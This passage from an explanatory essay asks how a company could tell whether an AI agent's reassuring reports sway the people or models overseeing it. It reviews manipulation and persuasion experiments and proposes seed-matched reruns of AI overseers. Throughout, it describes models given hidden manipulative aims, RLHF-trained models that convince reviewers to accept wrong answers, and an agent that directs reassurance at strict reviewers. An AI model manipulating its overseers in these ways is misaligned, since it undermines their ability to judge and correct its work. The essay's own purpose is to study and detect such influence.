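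The effects on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The immediate effect is the relevant one for a reviewer who approves a change within minutes of reading a report. The later figures are more useful to a company worried about how months of reports might shape her judgement, but they were measured after a single conversation, and she would keep reading new reports.

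### Does manipulative language predict influence?

The evidence is weak that manipulative language changes minds reliably enough for a company to estimate an agent's influence by scanning its messages. In the policy chats, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's responses when they had told it to manipulate and in 8.8% when they hadn't, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. The instruction did help in some other cases. In health, for example, only the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards.

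These comparisons estimate the effect of telling a model to manipulate people, because the researchers randomly assigned that instruction. They don't show the effect of any particular tactic, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the tactics. People moved less towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it attacked other groups, but the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. Similarly, reassurance looked harmful in the company's logs because the coding agent sent it to strict reviewers.

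*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores from existing manipulation detectors correlate with how much people's beliefs change. In the experiment, 1,035 people in the US and UK sought everyday advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim, either harmful or benevolent, in four of the six conditions. Of the nine scores tested, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of each person's change in belief, and the correlation was just 0.137.

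The outcome they used explains part of this. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale, but that average ignores direction and includes people who talked to a model without a hidden aim. It would be above zero even if the conversations had no effect. Suppose each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two ratings by the same person would then differ by about 11 points on average, and no detector could predict those differences from the conversation. The average change is about 3 points when direction is counted, partly because models with harmful aims and models with benevolent aims moved beliefs in opposite directions.

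The direction of the changes is clearer evidence of influence, since harmful aims roughly doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief. The study doesn't show whether those shifts lasted or affected what anyone did.

In the experiments on expert persuaders, the amount of information in a conversation predicted persuasion much better. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that someone could in principle check. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of what they heard that was false.

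The researchers also intervened on this advantage by making the AI write at human length and speed. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect (2.8 to 5.5) and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is good evidence that length and speed together matter. But the limits also cut the average number of claims from about 37 to 12, so the intervention was fat-handed and the experiment can't show whether making fewer claims caused the loss. Similarly, a company that found its reviewers approving longer reports more often couldn't tell from that alone whether the length or the extra claims were responsible.

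### Telling people about the manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and varied what people knew about it. All 488 participants asked for advice from a model that was secretly trying to move them towards a harmful belief. After the model's third reply, 238 of them began to see on-screen labels for its tactics and hidden aims. Belief moved 15.3 points towards the model's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

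The difference of 12.1 points is the average effect of the labels on people talking to a manipulative agent. It doesn't measure the effect of the agent itself, because nobody in the study talked to a harmless one. The 15.3 points aren't a reliable measure of that effect either, because they come from comparing people with their own earlier ratings. The researchers offered each participant the topics on which that person's belief and confidence were lowest, and ratings picked for being unusually low tend to rise the next time, even if nothing happens in between. This rise affects both groups equally, so it doesn't change the 12.1-point difference, but it may account for some of the 15.3 points.

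The labels lowered people's ratings of how ethical the agent was by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. A reviewer could likewise come to distrust an agent and still approve much of its work. The study measured only intentions, so we don't know how large the effect on behaviour would have been.

The labels came from the agent's own record of which tactic it had planned to use. A company couldn't get labels this way either, because a real manipulator wouldn't supply that record. When Smith and colleagues had another language model identify the tactics from the text, it hardly agreed with human judges.

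### People who check AI output

The people in these studies were all forming their own opinions or making personal choices, whereas an overseer has to judge whether someone else's work is good enough. An experiment can score that judgement against the right answer, as Wen and colleagues (2024) did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether each of the model's answers was correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

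The comparison estimates the effect of changing the model's policy, which a developer needs to know when deciding how to train it. It doesn't show that any particular answer became more convincing, because the training also changed which wrong answers the model gave. Suppose the model gave 50 wrong answers before training, and people rejected 20 that were obviously wrong and accepted two-thirds of the other 30, or 40% of the total. If training replaced the 20 obvious mistakes with subtle ones as convincing as the other 30, people would accept 67%, even though no subtle mistake had become more convincing. To tell whether the model's explanations had become more convincing, researchers would have to keep the answer fixed and vary only the explanation.

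Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put 274 participants in charge of a simulated autonomous delivery drone. The drone ran into a problem ten times, and each time participants had seven seconds to choose what it should do. An AI assistant greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one of the original six. In the first nine rounds, the assistant always left the correct action available.

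People with only one available action chose faster and more accurately than those with two, four or six, and they felt less responsible for the crash in the last round. Accuracy and felt responsibility both differed significantly across the four groups (p < 0.001), but the groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from each other. People with one option could reject it but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, so the assistant determined nearly all their actions.

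The researchers designed the last round so that every action led to a crash. By the but-for test, the choice of action therefore made no difference in any of the groups. Yet people who had more than one option felt they had caused more of what happened than people who had just one. The study therefore measured how restricting choices affects people's sense of causing an outcome, which can differ from what the outcome really depended on. A company that asked its reviewers how much the agent had influenced them could be misled in the same way.

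Faas and colleagues recruited participants online without requiring experience with drones, and the drone couldn't argue for its decisions. None of these experiments tested people whose job is to oversee AI agents. A professional reviewer might be harder to persuade because she knows the code, or easier because she has many other changes to review. A company could test this by inserting known faults into some code changes and randomising the reports on both safe and faulty ones. It could then measure whether reassurance mainly increases approval of good changes or bad ones.

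### Running the overseer again

If the overseer is an AI model, the company can save the model's full input, replace the reassuring report with a plain one and run the review again. It couldn't do this with a human reviewer. Nothing else has to change, so the replacement can meet all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention. If the company also restores the model's memory before each run, the model can't learn over repeated runs that someone is swapping reports.

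Removing a message takes more care than replacing it. If the instructions tell the overseer to assess "the report below" and there isn't one, the overseer may reject the change because something seems to be missing. If the agent and the overseer exchanged several messages, the company also has to decide whether to keep the ones that came after the report or have both models write new ones. Keeping them isolates the report's direct effect on the verdict, while having the models write new ones gives its total effect, including the effect of anything it led them to say later.

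Suppose first that the overseer always gives the same verdict on the same input. The company runs it on 1,000 changes, each with a reassuring report, and it approves 800. The company then runs it on the same changes without the reports, and it approves 400. The human lottery had the same approval rates, which only narrowed the probability of necessity to between 0.5 and 0.75. Here the company can count how many of the 800 approvals became rejections without the report. If 400 did, the probability is 0.5, and if 600 did, it is 0.75. The company also learns whether each approval depended on the report.

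Some of those answers may be fragile, because an extra blank line could reverse a close verdict. The company can check this by trying many wordings of both reports. If almost every reassuring version leads to approval and almost every plain one to rejection, it can reasonably conclude that the reassurance changed the verdict.

These results apply to that particular overseer, and a company shouldn't treat them as a substitute for testing people. When Shen and colleagues asked four language models to read a conversation and predict the person's final belief, the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at only 0.38 to 0.46, and the typical error was at least 20 points. When Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini manipulative instructions, it used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its responses to simulated people, more than twice the rate with real participants.

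### Using the same random numbers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different verdicts. The company can account for this by running Tuesday's review many times with each report. Suppose the overseer approves the change 98% of the time with the reassuring report and 3% of the time with no report. The probability that an approval depended on the reassurance is then between 0.97 and 0.99, whatever we assume about the randomness. But if the rates are 80% and 40%, the range is again 0.5 to 0.75, and more runs won't narrow it.

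The company can fix the random seed, then repeat Tuesday's run with only the report changed. The seed is the number that determines the sequence a program's random-number generator produces. Small differences in how computers round their calculations can still alter a model's output when the seed is the same, so the company should first repeat the run with nothing changed. If the original verdict doesn't come back, a different verdict after a plain report is weak evidence that the report made the difference.

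Matched seeds can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the average effect. Suppose the overseer approves whenever a single random number falls below its approval rate, which is 80% in one run and 40% in the other. The average effect is 0.4 whether or not the two runs use the same number, but using the same number removes some of the noise from the comparison, so the company needs 40% fewer pairs of runs for the same precision.

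Matched seeds also give a definite answer about Tuesday. As shown above, that answer can depend on how the program uses a single random number. It can also depend on how many random numbers the program uses before the verdict. Suppose the overseer writes out its reasoning before the verdict, using one random number per word, and the reasoning doesn't affect the approval rates. If the reasoning is one word longer in the second run, the random number used for the original verdict is now used for a word of the reasoning, and the verdict uses a new one. The two verdicts are then unrelated except through the approval rates, and the probability of necessity is 0.6. It would have been 0.5 if the reasoning had stayed the same length.

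The method of turning random numbers into words also matters. Suppose that in the earlier case, where the overseer can approve, ask for changes or reject, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after a reassuring report, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with no report. One method lays the three verdicts end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number lands. Another, called the Gumbel-max method, draws a separate random number for each verdict, adds it to the logarithm of that verdict's probability, and picks the verdict with the highest total. Both methods produce each verdict with its given probability.

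On Tuesday the overseer approved after a reassuring report. The table shows the probability of each verdict in a rerun without the report.

| How the program uses random numbers | Approve | Ask for changes | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, line ordered approve, ask, reject | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Same number, line ordered approve, reject, ask | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gumbel-max, same three numbers | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
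| New numbers in the rerun | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The first two rows match the earlier results for a human reviewer, whose order nobody could check. Here an engineer can read the order in the code, so there is a fact about what this program would have done with Tuesday's seed. But the engineer could switch the program to another row tomorrow without changing how often the overseer gives any verdict on any report. If a customer's claim depended on whether the overseer would have rejected the change or only asked for improvements, that switch could change whether the claim succeeds.

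The company would do better to report the approval rates for Tuesday's change and the range they allow and, if it adds a seed-matched answer, to name the sampling method. For the change with approval rates of 98% and 3%, the choice of method hardly affects the conclusion about whether the approval depended on the report.
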